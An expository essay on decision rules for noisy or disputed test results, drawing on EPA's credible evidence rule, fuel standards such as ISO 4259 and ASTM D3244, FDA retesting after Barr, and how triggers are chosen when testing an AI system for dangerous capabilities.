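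EPA gives the example of a permit that names Method 25A for measuring volatile organic compounds, which are chemicals that evaporate easily. Records of the plant's operating conditions could help prove a violation if someone had compared similar conditions with emissions during a Method 25A test. Without a link like this, the records would not show what the test would have measured.

This is almost the reverse of the rule in *Veba*, where it did not help the sellers that their gasoil would have passed the specified test. Under EPA's wording, that fact would have decided the case, because compliance depends only on what the specified test would have shown.

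A court in Illinois had to choose between these approaches in *BP Amoco v. Flint Hills* (2009). The buyer of an industrial plant sought compensation under the sale contract, claiming that the plant had breached its air permit before the sale. According to Howard and colleagues, the court held that the credible evidence rule applied only to federal enforcement actions and limited the buyer to the test methods in the permit. The same emissions could therefore count as a violation in a case brought by EPA but not in a private contract claim.

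### Smoke measured by eye and by instrument

The opacity of smoke is the percentage of light it blocks, and in several of the American cases the limit was 20%. Under Method 9, a trained observer looks at the plume with the sun at a prescribed angle and estimates its opacity. A continuous opacity monitor has its own calibrated light source and can measure at any hour.

Suppose a plant's opacity limit is 20%, averaged over six minutes, and one night its monitor shows a steady 35% for six minutes. To use this reading under the credible evidence rule, EPA would have to relate it to Method 9. The monitor measures opacity in the same units as a Method 9 observer, and its reading covers the full averaging period. The reading is good evidence of a violation if the monitor was working properly and the plant was not starting up, shutting down or malfunctioning, since many limits do not apply at those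 times. One minute at 50% followed by five minutes at 10% would not be evidence of a violation, because the six-minute average is under 17%.

One objection to the night-time reading is that nobody could have performed Method 9 in the dark. EPA answers that the monitor's lamp replaces sunlight, so the agency need not prove that the sun was shining. It treats daylight as something an observer needs to see the smoke, not as a condition of the limit. This is sensible, but EPA applies similar reasoning to conditions inside the plant. If a test must be run at a certain percentage of full capacity, EPA considers that the limit still applies at other levels of output. A company has a better argument against that position, because running a plant harder can change what it emits, whereas darkness only changes what an observer can see.

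EPA also uses data from opacity monitors to certify the human observers, whose method is the benchmark for the monitors. In *Grand Canyon Trust v. Public Service Company of New Mexico* (2003), an environmental group in New Mexico asked the court to exclude a utility's Method 9 results, arguing that the monitor data were irrefutable. The court refused, saying that monitor data might be admissible but that the utility could dispute their accuracy or use Method 9 results to contradict them.

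Environmental groups sued Georgia Power over thousands of monitor readings above the limit. The company had no Method 9 results to offer and argued instead that its own monitors were unreliable. The trial court rejected that argument and accepted the readings as sufficient initial proof of violations, but an appeals court later reversed the decision on other grounds.

### Does better evidence tighten the limit?

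Industry groups argued that the credible evidence rule would make existing limits stricter without the rulemaking that the Clean Air Act requires. One objection was that a newer, more sensitive instrument might detect emissions above the limit when the reference method would have shown compliance. The rule's wording addresses this, at least in principle, because a reading from the new instrument counts only as evidence of what the reference method would have found.

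Their objection about frequency is harder to answer. If even a well-run plant exceeds its limit 5% of the time, at random, one test a year will detect an exceedance about once in 20 years. A monitor that produces an average every six minutes will record about 4,400 exceedances a year, even though the plant's smoke and the limit are the same. Some companies claimed that EPA had always accepted this variation and had allowed for it by testing rarely.

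EPA compared continuous monitors to police radar guns, which catch more speeding drivers without changing the speed limit. It pointed out that the Act defines an emission limit as a restriction "on a continuous basis". Regulations excuse plants during start-up and malfunctions, which would be unnecessary if limits applied only during tests. The Act also lets EPA order extra tests whenever it sees fit, but on the companies' theory each one would unlawfully tighten the limit.

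EPA could also cite industry's own arguments. In *National Lime Association v. EPA* (1980), lime producers objected that EPA's data did not show that they could meet a limit continuously. The D.C. Circuit agreed, holding that a uniform limit must be one that plants can meet under the most adverse conditions that can reasonably be expected to recur. After using that principle to get limits relaxed, companies could not easily claim that the limits applied only on test days.

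The companies' best historical evidence was EPA's 1973 statement that data from some monitors would not, on their own, be the basis for enforcement. EPA replied that it had taken that position because of the cost and uncertain accuracy of early monitors, and that both had since improved.

To show that plants could comply, EPA cited a 1993 study by one of its regional offices. In that region, 95% of the plants with sulfur dioxide monitors were within their limits about 97% of the time. The remaining 3% included start-ups and other excused periods, so violations took up less time than that. These data suggest that few limits were impossible to meet. But 3% of a year is about 11 days, all of which an annual test would probably miss. The data therefore also support the companies' complaint that monitors would expose them to many more allegations. EPA answered that it rarely went to court over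 brief, harmless exceedances. A company might still prefer a limit it could be sure of meeting, especially since private citizens can sue too.

The radar-gun analogy works if the limit was always meant to apply at all times. It is weaker if EPA derived the limit from a few short tests at plants whose emissions vary. EPA acknowledged that it had worried about the small number of test runs when it set some limits, and said that where appropriate it had compensated by raising the limit, lengthening the averaging period or allowing some excess emissions. Whether it compensated enough has to be judged separately for each limit.

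The D.C. Circuit took much the same view in August 1998. In *Clean Air Implementation Project v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Randolph (1998) held that the industry groups had sued too early. There were about 130 reference tests and no fixed list of credible evidence, so the court could not tell which standards the rule would affect, if any. EPA gave an assurance that other evidence must be "related" to the reference test, but Randolph found this "highly abstruse". The court neither upheld the rule nor struck it down, so a company that EPA sued on the basis of other evidence could still argue that the rule had changed its particular standard.

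A different appeals court gave a partial answer in *Sierra Club v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2005), a case about a coal plant in Alabama. Observers had performed Method 9 there on between one and fifteen days a year, covering at most 0.5% of the plant's operating time, so the environmental groups relied on data from the plant's monitors. The court accepted the comparison with radar guns, but it would not let monitor data prove violations from before 20 May 1999, when Alabama adopted its own credible evidence rule. The judges reasoned that EPA would not have insisted that every state adopt the rule if it changed nothing. The claims about later emissions failed because the utility was immune from suit.

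### Two ways to measure asbestos

An opacity monitor and a Method 9 observer estimate the same quantity, but the government's method in *United States v. San Diego Gas & Electric* measured a different one.

The case arose from work in 2000 at a site in Lemon Grove, California, where a contractor for the utility removed old wrapping from pipes. Voice of San Diego's *The Latest Twist in Lemon Grove's Asbestos Case* (2009) reports that prosecutors accused the utility and its contractor of failing to dampen the site and take other steps to keep asbestos out of the air. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that supported the defence, says in *Appeals Court Orders New Trial in Abusive Criminal Prosecution* (2009) that federal rules required these precautions only if the wrapping contained more than 1% asbestos and crumbled under hand pressure.

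Pipe wrap has several layers, and laboratories had two methods for calculating its asbestos percentage. Under the older method, which EPA wrote into the definition of regulated material in 1990, the analyst measures the asbestos in each layer and combines the results into a single figure for the whole sample. In 1993 EPA published what it considered an improved method, under which the analyst reports each layer separately. Prosecutors argued that a single layer above 1% was enough to bring all the wrapping under the rules.

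Suppose one layer of felt makes up 12% of the wrap's thickness and is 5% asbestos, while the other layers contain none. The older method gives 0.6%, so the law does not regulate the wrap. The newer method gives 5% for the felt, and on the prosecutors' theory the whole wrap is regulated. In a 1994 notice, which Howard and colleagues quote, EPA told laboratories that samples they had previously classed as asbestos-free might now have layers that counted as containing asbestos.

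EPA had a reasonable motive, since averaging the layers can hide one that is rich in asbestos. But it never put the 1993 method through rulemaking, whereas Texas and New Jersey changed their state rules to adopt the newer approach. Some states later accepted either method, so the same piece of wrap could be regulated under one and unregulated under the other.

In November 2006 the federal district court dismissed the charges that depended on the 1993 method. The court held that EPA could not replace the test in the regulation's definition without making a new regulation. Prosecutors obtained another indictment and in 2007 won convictions of the utility, one of its employees and the contractor's supervisor. The judge then ordered a new trial because of doubts about the test results. According to Howard and colleagues, 12 of the 18 samples the prosecution relied on were debris that did not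 represent the wrap, two were incomplete, and the laboratories had tested the other four by methods that did not conform to the regulation.

The government cited the credible evidence rule to get its samples admitted, arguing that departures from the official method affected how much weight the results deserved, not whether a jury could hear them. In March 2009 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. It ruled that even if the rule applied to these charges, a trial judge could still exclude evidence that was likely to mislead a jury more than inform it.

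Prosecutors then offered 27 samples for the new trial, and in August 2009 Judge Dana Sabraw excluded all of them. The government had not shown that some samples included every layer of the wrap, and it could not prove who had collected others or that they came from the site. According to Voice of San Diego, the judge noted that the government had once had about nine miles of wrap to sample, and that the remainder would fit in a sandwich bag. By October the charges had been dropped and the case was over.

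Results from the 1993 method could have been useful evidence of what the 1990 method would have shown. Anyone who knows the thickness and asbestos content of every layer can calculate the average, but the calculation is impossible if some layers are missing and unreliable if the thickness is measured inaccurately. The Atlantic Legal Foundation, which filed a brief in the case, reports that the government's main analyst used a plastic ruler on a layer less than a millimetre thick and conceded that this could inflate the result by as much as 100%, which in the invented example would turn a legal 0.6% into an illegal 1.2%.

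### When the rule leaves out a test condition

Some companies objected to the credible evidence rule on constitutional grounds, arguing that they could not know in advance what evidence EPA might use against them. American courts require an agency to give fair notice of what a regulation demands before it penalises anyone. EPA replied that this requirement covers the standard a company must meet, not every kind of evidence that could prove a violation. Defendants in other lawsuits do not receive a list of admissible evidence beforehand. EPA's answer is a good one when the standard is clear without the evidence. But a seat belt case, which the D.C. Circuit decided two months after the credible evidence case, shows how a missing detail in the test can leave the standard itself unclear.

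The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, requires seat belt anchorages to withstand a pull that rises to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds and stays there for another 10. Testers apply the force through a pelvic body block, an L-shaped piece of metal that represents a human pelvis. The standard did not specify where on the seat to put the block.

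In *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation*, Chief Judge Edwards (1998) describes how this omission led to opposite results in two tests. In 1993 Chrysler tested the design of its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus cars with the block against the seat back, and the anchorages passed. In July 1995 NHTSA's contractor tested a Cirrus with the block further forward (about four inches, according to correspondence published by NHTSA). It moved the block to stop the belt's webbing and buckles from breaking, although the standard would have allowed it to replace the webbing with wire rope. One anchorage failed after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds.

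Nobody attributed the failure to a laboratory error, and the anchorages also failed when Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward. Chrysler maintained that it had passed using a permissible procedure. NHTSA ordered a recall of about 91,000 cars, Chrysler refused, and the government sued.

NHTSA had a serious argument that the block could be anywhere from 2 to 6.5 inches in front of the seat back, a range based on the belt lengths needed by passengers from an average six-year-old to a very large man. In 1991 it had announced that when a standard leaves a test condition open, vehicles should normally pass under every version of that condition. This presumption prevents manufacturers from choosing the most favourable setting. Belts can also be at any adjustment in a crash, so a car whose anchorages hold in only one position may not protect everyone who sits in it.

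But that range came from a different safety standard, and the 1991 announcement did not mention the block. NHTSA's diagram of the test showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had run tests that way. The trial judge agreed that Chrysler could not have known about the requirement but still ordered the recall, holding that a recall did not require reasonable notice. On appeal, NHTSA argued that courts had found a lack of notice unconstitutional only where an agency imposed a penalty or other punitive measure. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in October 1998 and reversed the recall order. Edwards reasoned that a recall costs a great deal of money, so it deprives a company of property just as a fine does. If NHTSA wanted manufacturers to test across that range, it had to put the range in the standard or at least refer to it there.

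EPA's approach to proof would not have helped NHTSA. A court can't decide whether the cars would have passed the proper test without knowing which test is the proper one, and the standard allowed two that produced different results. More measurements, however accurate, could only have confirmed that the anchorages held with the block in one place and failed with it in the other.

Even after the ruling, NHTSA can order a recall of a vehicle that meets every standard if the vehicle has a safety defect. Edwards limited his holding to cases in which no defect was at issue, and NHTSA had never claimed that these cars were defective.

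## How is a result close to the limit decided?

Even if everyone agrees on the method, the sample and the test conditions, a reading can be too close to the limit to show which side the true value is on. In the invented diesel dispute, the refiner's reading was 9.6 mg/kg and the buyer's was 10.5, against a limit of 10. Laboratories report the uncertainty of a reading as an expanded uncertainty, U, usually chosen so that the range within U of the reading has about a 95% chance of containing the true value. If U is 1 mg/kg here, the refiner's reading is compatible with a true value from 8.6 to 10.6, and the buyer's with one from 9.5 to 11.5.

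Both ranges include the limit, so the verdict depends on the decision rule. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) adopted from a joint committee of measurement bodies, treats the choice of rule as a business or policy decision. Statistics can only show how often each rule will lead to each kind of mistake.

### Guard bands and who bears the risk

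The acceptance limit is the highest reading that counts as a pass, and it need not equal the legal limit. For a maximum, such as the sulfur limit, the formula is:

acceptance limit = legal limit − w, where w = r × U

The width of the guard band is w, and r is a multiplier that the parties or the regulator choose. A positive w makes the test harder to pass, and a negative w makes it easier. With U at 1 mg/kg, the three common rules treat the two diesel readings differently:

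| Decision rule | w | Highest passing reading | Reading of 9.6 | Reading of 10.5 | Who bears more of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 0 | 10 | pass | fail | both sides |
| Guarded acceptance | U | 9 | fail | fail | refiner |
| Guarded rejection | −U | 11 | pass | pass | buyer |

Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk". If a reading is exactly 10, the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower, so a wrong decision could harm either side.

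Under guarded acceptance, the refiner has to show that the fuel complies. According to OIML, if the guard band is as wide as U, a cargo that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit, and the chance is that high only when the reading is exactly 9. However, the refiner will either have some compliant cargoes rejected or have to remove more sulfur than the law requires.

Guarded rejection puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a breach. OIML gives the example of a police radar whose standard uncertainty (half of U) is 2% of the speed. If the limit is 100 km/h and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded it, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. Many drivers doing 104 km/h will not be ticketed, and other road users bear that risk.

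Rule-makers can choose other multipliers. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories, lists a guard band of 0.83U for a risk of wrong acceptance below 5%, and one of 3U for a risk below one in a million. Laboratories can also report a "conditional pass" or "conditional fail" for readings near the limit. This is more informative than a simple pass or fail, but the contract must then specify what happens to a cargo that conditionally fails.

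A guard band that depends on U also affects how carefully people measure. Suppose a poor laboratory has a U of 3 mg/kg instead of 1. Under guarded acceptance, the refiner would need a reading of 7 or less, so it would have a reason to pay for a better laboratory. Under guarded rejection, the poor laboratory could not fail the fuel unless it read above 13, so the refiner would benefit from the imprecision. Regulators often avoid this by fixing the margin or capping the uncertainty. The World Anti-Doping Agency, for instance, bases the margin it adds to its threshold on the largest uncertainty it permits, and ILAC notes that this margin is the same for every laboratory, however precise.

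### The 0.59R rule for fuels

Oil companies rarely negotiate a value for U. They rely on the reproducibility, R, that comes with each standard test method. The method's developers determine R by sending portions of the same fuels to many laboratories and measuring how much the results scatter. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Utilization of Test Data to Determine Conformance with Specifications* (2020), also known as D3244 and since replaced by a newer edition, defines R so that two laboratories correctly using the same method on identical material would get results that differ by more than R only about one time in 20.

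Under the international standard ISO 4259, a single result must exceed a maximum limit by more than 0.59R to show a breach with 95% confidence. If single results from different laboratories are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. R is the value that 95% of these differences are smaller than, so it equals 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. If a fuel's true value is exactly at the limit, only 5% of single results will be more than 1.645σ above it, which is 0.59R.

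The supplier's calculation works in the opposite direction. According to the draft text of the latest edition, ISO's *Petroleum and related products* (2026), a supplier with one result can be 95% confident that the fuel complies only if the result is at least 0.59R below a maximum limit. But ISO offers both figures as guidance. A supplier may release fuel whenever its own result meets the specification, however narrowly, although if that result is exactly at the limit, a retest has only a 50% chance of passing.

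Applying this to the density limit in *Veba*, 0.876 kilograms per litre, requires a value for R. Manipuzha (2026), in *Why Precision Data Matters*, an article for the shipping insurer West P&I, says that a marine fuel with a density limit of 991.0 kilograms per cubic metre fails only above 991.9. The published R behind that margin must be about 1.5 kilograms per cubic metre, or 0.0015 kilograms per litre. It applies to heavy residual fuel, and the figure for clear gasoil is probably somewhat smaller, but it shows the scale:

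0.59 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.0009

A reading of 0.8751 or less would then give a seller 95% confidence of compliance, and a reading above 0.8769 would give a buyer 95% confidence of a breach. A reading between those figures would establish neither at that level of confidence. The Antwerp inspectors' reading of 0.8750 would just have met the seller's condition, although they used a more accurate method, which has its own R.

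ExxonMobil, which sells marine fuel, rightly says that this approach helps avoid disputes over differences that come only from the test. But as a test of breach, the 0.59R rule is a form of guarded rejection, so the buyer bears the risk. In the grade that Manipuzha discusses, the usual limit for aluminium and silicon particles, which can damage a ship's engine, is 60 mg/kg, but a single result shows a breach only above 72. If the true content were exactly 72, half of all tests would miss the breach. Similarly, a fuel that must not give off ignitable vapour below 60°C fails only if its test result is below 56.5°C. Where a limit protects a ship's crew, there is a case for placing the margin on the other side of the limit.

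Manipuzha also writes that a supplier's fuel counts as compliant if the supplier's own result is no more than 0.59R over the limit. The ISO draft is stricter and lets a supplier release fuel that failed the supplier's own test only if the customer agrees. Manipuzha adds that the parties cannot remove the boundary by negotiation, but the ISO draft lets them agree beforehand on an alternative procedure, which takes into account how critical the specification is.

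Several results slightly over the limit can together provide strong evidence of a violation, even when one alone would not. If a buyer receives five batches in a row that each test slightly over the limit, ISO considers this compelling evidence that at least one batch is off-specification. Even if every batch were exactly at the limit, each would have a 50% chance of failing, so all five would fail only one time in 32.

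### Reconciling the seller's and the buyer's results

The 0.59R rule applies to a single result, but a dispute usually begins with two conflicting results. Suppliers commonly test a batch once and ship it if it passes (ASTM Standardization News, 2012), so a buyer's retest will sometimes contradict a certificate the supplier issued honestly.

In an example from ISO's draft, gasoline must have an octane number of at least 95.0, and R is 0.7. The supplier measures 95.1 and the buyer measures 94.7. The buyer's result is below the limit, but it would have to be below about 94.6, which is 0.59R below the limit, to show a breach. The two results differ by 0.4, which is less than R, so under the general rule both are acceptable and their average, 94.9, becomes the best estimate. An average of two laboratories' results is more precise than either result, so the margin shrinks to 0.42R, or about 0.3.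 The average is only 0.1 below the limit, so it doesn't show a breach either.

If two results differ by more than R, ISO treats both as suspect, and each laboratory has to obtain at least three further acceptable results. The laboratories then compare their averages against an allowance slightly smaller than R. For octane, the allowance falls only from 0.7 to about 0.68, because most of the scatter is between laboratories and repeating the test within one laboratory does little to reduce it. If the averages still disagree and the parties dispute compliance, they move to a formal procedure that begins with negotiation.

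Either side can use these margins only if its laboratory meets ISO's requirements. The laboratory must show, from at least 30 recent results over at least 15 days, that its own scatter is no greater than the published R implies. It must also take part in comparison schemes, where these exist, to show that its results are not consistently too high or too low.

ASTM's procedure always ends in a single number, the assigned test value. The seller and the buyer each test the agreed sample, and if the results are within R of each other, the assigned value is their average. If not, they discard both results and test again. If the new results are also too far apart, a third laboratory tests the fuel. The parties average all three results if the highest and lowest are within 1.2R, and otherwise average the closest two. ASTM admits that this last step is not strictly sound statistically and explains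 that the sample has usually run out by then. If neither laboratory is biased, about 95% of disputes end after the first pair of tests and about 95% of the rest after the second, so only about one in 400 should reach the third laboratory.

The parties compare the assigned value with an acceptance limit that they must have fixed before testing. They first choose P, the probability of accepting a product whose true value is exactly at the specification limit. For a maximum limit and two laboratories, the formula is:

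acceptance limit = specification limit + 0.255 × R × D

The factor 0.255R is the standard deviation of the average of two laboratories' results, and D is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to P. For specifications it calls non-critical, ASTM recommends a P of 95%, which makes D about 1.645. For critical specifications, where the buyer needs a high degree of assurance, it recommends a P of 5%, which makes D about −1.645. A P of 50% makes D zero, so the acceptance limit equals the specification limit.

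Suppose the seller of the gasoil measures 0.8752 and the buyer measures 0.8766. The results differ by less than R, which is 0.0015, so they are averaged to give an assigned value of 0.8759. The acceptance limit is 0.8766 if density is non-critical, 0.8760 if the parties share the risk, and 0.8754 if density is critical. The gasoil therefore passes under the first two rules and fails under the third, so the verdict depends on an earlier commercial choice between them.

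ASTM's procedure would also have resolved the diesel dispute if both laboratories had used the same method and their results were within R of each other. ASTM wants the parties to agree on a rounding rule. If they have not, it recommends rounding to the number of digits in the specification. The average of 10.05 would then round to an assigned value of 10, and under shared risk the buyer would have to take the cargo.

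### Twenty attempts by an AI system

The same reasoning applies to a test of an AI system. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is 50% or more. The true rate is the share of attempts that would succeed over a very long run. The developer makes 20 independent attempts, each equally likely to succeed, and counts the successes. The decision rule is to treat the model as over the threshold if the number of successes reaches a set value, called the trigger.

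The obvious trigger is 10, since 10 out of 20 is 50%. This is simple acceptance. The chance of exactly k successes is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed, written C(20, k), multiplied by the probability of each such pattern. For a model whose true rate is exactly 50%, every pattern of 20 successes and failures has the same probability, 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The developer misses this model whenever it succeeds nine times or fewer:

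P(9 or fewer) = [C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, 9)] ÷ 2²⁰ = 431,910 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 41%

Lowering the trigger to 7 creates a guard band of three successes. The developer now misses the model only if it succeeds six times or fewer:

P(6 or fewer) = (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 + 38,760) ÷ 1,048,576 = 60,460 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 6%

The lower trigger also catches models that are well below the threshold. For one with a true success rate of 20%, the chance of seven or more successes is:

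P(7 or more) = 1 − [C(20, 0) × 0.2⁰ × 0.8²⁰ + … + C(20, 6) × 0.2⁶ × 0.8¹⁴] ≈ 1 − 0.913 ≈ 9%

With a trigger of 10, that model would set off a false alarm only about 0.3% of the time. The same sums for other true success rates show how much the choice of trigger matters:

| True success rate | Flagged with a trigger of 10 | Flagged with a trigger of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 30% | 5% | 39% |
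| 40% | 24% | 75% |
| 50% | 59% | 94% |
| 60% | 87% | 99% |

A trigger of 7 is an example of guarded acceptance. The developer bears most of the risk, because it will often have to add safeguards to a model with a true rate of 30% or 40%. A developer that wanted clear evidence of danger before acting might prefer guarded rejection, with a trigger of 14. A model exactly at the threshold would then reach the trigger only 6% of the time, and the public would bear the risk the other 94% of the time.

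These percentages assume a known true rate, but a developer has only a result and wants to know whether to believe it. The answer also depends on which models the developer tests. Suppose nine of every ten models have a true rate of 20% and the tenth has a true rate of 50%. With a trigger of 7, every ten models will produce on average 0.78 false alarms and 0.94 correct ones, so about 45% of the alarms will be false. OIML similarly says that wrong verdicts are rarer in factories where few products are near the limit.

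A 20-attempt test can't reliably distinguish a true rate of 40% from one of 50%, whatever the trigger. When a fuel test is too imprecise for its specification, ISO requires the specification's writers to check whether they can widen the limits or improve the test. A developer can improve its test by making more attempts. With 100 attempts and a trigger of 43, the test would miss a model at the threshold about 7% of the time, much as before. But it would flag a model with a true rate of 30% less than 1% of the time, instead of 39%.

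The decision rule may affect whether the developer wants to pay for those attempts, just as it affected the refiner's choice of laboratory. Under guarded acceptance, more attempts help the developer because they raise the trigger from 35% of attempts to 43%. Under guarded rejection with a similar error rate, they lower the trigger from 70% to 58%, so a developer that wanted to avoid safeguards would do better with a small, uninformative test. A rule that requires clear evidence of danger therefore also needs a minimum number of attempts.

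The binomial sums account only for random variation within one laboratory's test, like the scatter when a fuel laboratory repeats its own measurement. For octane, the allowance for that scatter is 0.2, compared with 0.7 between laboratories. Two AI testers may also differ in their elicitation and harness, so the real chance of a wrong verdict near the threshold could be much higher than calculated.

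### Why the rule has to come first

Suppose the model succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts and the developer has not yet chosen a trigger. The developer can point out that 8 is fewer than 10, half the attempts. A critic can reply that a model with a true success rate of 50% would score 8 or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the result does not rule out danger. The critic can add that a cautious trigger of 7 would have flagged the model. Either trigger would have been reasonable if someone had adopted it before the test.

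An error rate is the share of all possible results that would lead to the wrong verdict, so calculating it requires knowing what the developer would have done after each result, including those that did not occur. If the developer considers triggers of 7 and 10 both defensible and chooses between them after seeing the score, it can use 10 whenever the model scores 7, 8 or 9. Its trigger is then effectively 10, and it misses a model at the threshold 41% of the time. But after a score of 5, it could announce a trigger of 7 and truthfully report that this rule misses only 6% of such models. If it would also have considered 14 after a high score, its real miss rate is 94%. Outsiders can't know which triggers it would have considered, and the developer may not know either, so neither the 6% nor the 41% describes what it actually did.

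Fuel traders face the same temptation, so ASTM requires the parties to agree on the acceptance limit before testing begins. ILAC expects a laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before measurement begins, because the same reading can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one.

Eight successes in 20 are the same evidence whether the developer chooses its rule before or after the test. If every true success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test, that result leaves about a 19% chance that the true rate is 50% or more. But the developer still has to decide how high that chance must be before it adds safeguards. If it decides after seeing the 19%, it can require at least 20% and so avoid adding them.

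## When can a second test displace the first?

English contract law lets the losing party escape a binding test result by showing a manifest error or a departure from instructions. Regulators and standards bodies set other conditions. These are often strict because whoever fails a test will usually ask for another, and would benefit greatly from an unconditional retest.

Suppose a drug company has made a bad batch, but the test is noisy enough that the batch passes 30% of the time. If the company may keep testing until it gets a pass, the batch is stopped only if every test fails. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is:

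1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

With ten tests it is 97%. The laboratory can perform every one of those tests perfectly and the batch is still bad.

### Drug batches that fail

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this practice "testing into compliance", and its inspectors have caught companies doing it. The leading case on what companies may do instead is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, which Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey decided in 1993 after hearing weeks of conflicting testimony. The FDA had asked for an order against Barr, a generic drug maker, partly because Barr had released batches after throwing out failing results.

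The government argued that a batch fails if it produces one out-of-specification result, meaning one outside the permitted range, that the company cannot show to be invalid. Its expert accepted that this would apply even to one bad tablet among a million tested. Wolin called the position extreme. Even a good batch will occasionally fail a noisy test. If a batch has a 99% chance of passing each test, a company that runs 20 tests has an 18% chance of at least one failure. The government's rule would therefore have given companies a reason to test as little as the law allowed.

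Under Barr's rule, if one result failed and a short investigation found no cause, two other analysts would each retest the same sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits, Barr released the batch. This is much stricter than testing until something passes. The bad batch in the example above would get through at most 36% of the time, compared with 83%. But Wolin rejected this rule as well. For a drug that must contain 90% to 110% of its labelled strength, results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass, although they are so close to the limit that the true value could easily be below 90. He also objected to applying one formula to every case, because a product with a history of trouble deserves more suspicion.

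Wolin required an investigation before any retest. The analyst must report the failing result to a supervisor, and together they check the notebook, calculations and instrument. If they find a laboratory error, the retest replaces the original result. If the cause lies in manufacturing, the original result is genuine and a retest can't replace it. Wolin accepted that investigators will sometimes find no cause, since small errors may leave no trace. The company must then do enough further testing to tell an anomaly from a real failure.

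Wolin left it to scientific judgment how many retests must pass to overturn a failure, but he noted testimony by FDA's own inspector that three passes out of four or five out of six would not be enough, while seven out of eight possibly would. The arithmetic supports the inspector. After one failure, the batch that passes 30% of tests would pass the next seven in a row only about once in 4,600 tries, and a batch that passes half its tests would do so once in 128.

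Wolin's opinion calls for case-by-case judgment about the number of retests and also for a predetermined point at which testing stops. The two are awkward to combine, because a company that decides how many retests a case deserves while the results are coming in has no real stopping point. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a revision of guidance from 2006, addresses this by having the company write down a maximum number of retests in advance. That number can vary with the precision of the test method, but not with the results.

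The guidance is not legally binding, but it explains what FDA expects under rules that are. If nobody finds an error in the first test, FDA sees "no scientific basis" for discarding a failing result in favour of passing ones. The company has to report all the results and consider them together, and it can't average them to turn a failure into a pass. In FDA's example, an initial result of 89% is followed by retests of 90% and 91%. The average of 90% is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the drug is weak.

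An investigation narrows down where the error could have occurred. If an analyst suspects the instrument, the laboratory can inject the same prepared solution again. If the second reading is normal, that is strong evidence that the instrument was at fault. Another low reading points to how the solution was prepared or to the drug itself, and the laboratory can then prepare a fresh solution from the original sample. FDA often wants a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, to do this. Taking a new sample from the batch is a more drastic step. In a badly mixed batch, some tablets are weak and others are not, so a good second sample doesn't contradict a bad first one. Wolin allowed resampling only where the official test method provides for it or where there is evidence, "not mere suspicion", that the first sample was unrepresentative.

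Companies also can't use a statistical outlier test to discard a chemical result. The test measures how far one result is from the others but doesn't identify the cause. Biological assays are an exception because living organisms respond so variably.

FDA allows a company to release a batch despite a failure it can't explain. In its example, the first result is 89.5%, against a minimum of 90%, and seven retests of the original sample fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory finds no error, the production records contain nothing unusual, the process has a good history, and other tests of the batch agree with the retests. The company may then conclude that the first result did not reflect the true quality of the batch. The failing result stays in the record, and the retests alone would not be enough to outweigh it.

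Most of this scrutiny applies to failures. A laboratory error that makes a failing batch appear to pass seldom triggers an investigation, although FDA asks companies to be cautious about results that are low but within the limits. A new failing result counts without special justification. If a batch of an approved drug already on sale fails a later test, the company has three working days to find the result invalid or report it to FDA.

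The *Barr* decision quickly influenced inspections elsewhere. *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, from the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that FDA sent its district offices a summary and revised its guide to inspecting laboratories. Barr and FDA later agreed on a court order covering products that Barr wanted to bring back. It required Barr to report failing results to FDA, including unexplained ones. According to Pink Sheet, the only exception was for results that Barr had clearly documented as laboratory errors.

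### When the second test uses a different method

A drug may also fail when tested by one method and pass when tested by another. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a nonprofit body whose drug standards have legal force, lets companies use an alternative method if they validate it and show that its results are at least as good as the official method's. Many companies do so because a newer method is faster or easier to automate. But in a dispute, only the official method's result is conclusive.

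An official result can therefore displace an alternative one without anyone finding an error in the alternative test, but an alternative result cannot displace an official one, even if the alternative method is more accurate. The sellers in *Veba* lost the benefit of their density reading for much the same reason. Drug companies, however, know in advance that they may use an alternative method for everyday work, at the risk that someone will check the drug by the official one.

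A passing result from the official method doesn't protect a drug permanently either. FDA cites the USP principle that a drug must meet the standard any time someone applies the official test. A company therefore can't answer an inspector's failing result by citing its own earlier pass, and has to make the drug well inside the limits. If a method's results have a standard deviation of one percentage point, a batch with a true strength of 90% would fail half of all tests against a 90% minimum, while a batch at 93% would fail about one in 740.

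### Factories that dispute their own reports

Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory that discharges waste into a river must have a permit, test its own wastewater and send the results to the authorities. Those reports are the main evidence against it if it exceeds its permit limits. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a company can later argue that its own laboratory got the numbers wrong.

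The Ninth Circuit gave a stricter answer in *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Company of California* (Pregerson, 1987), holding that a company whose reports show an exceedance "may not impeach its own reports by showing sampling error". The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had relied on Union Oil's reports to sue the company over 76 alleged violations at a refinery near San Francisco. The trial judge had excused all of them, some because the company blamed errors in sampling or analysis.

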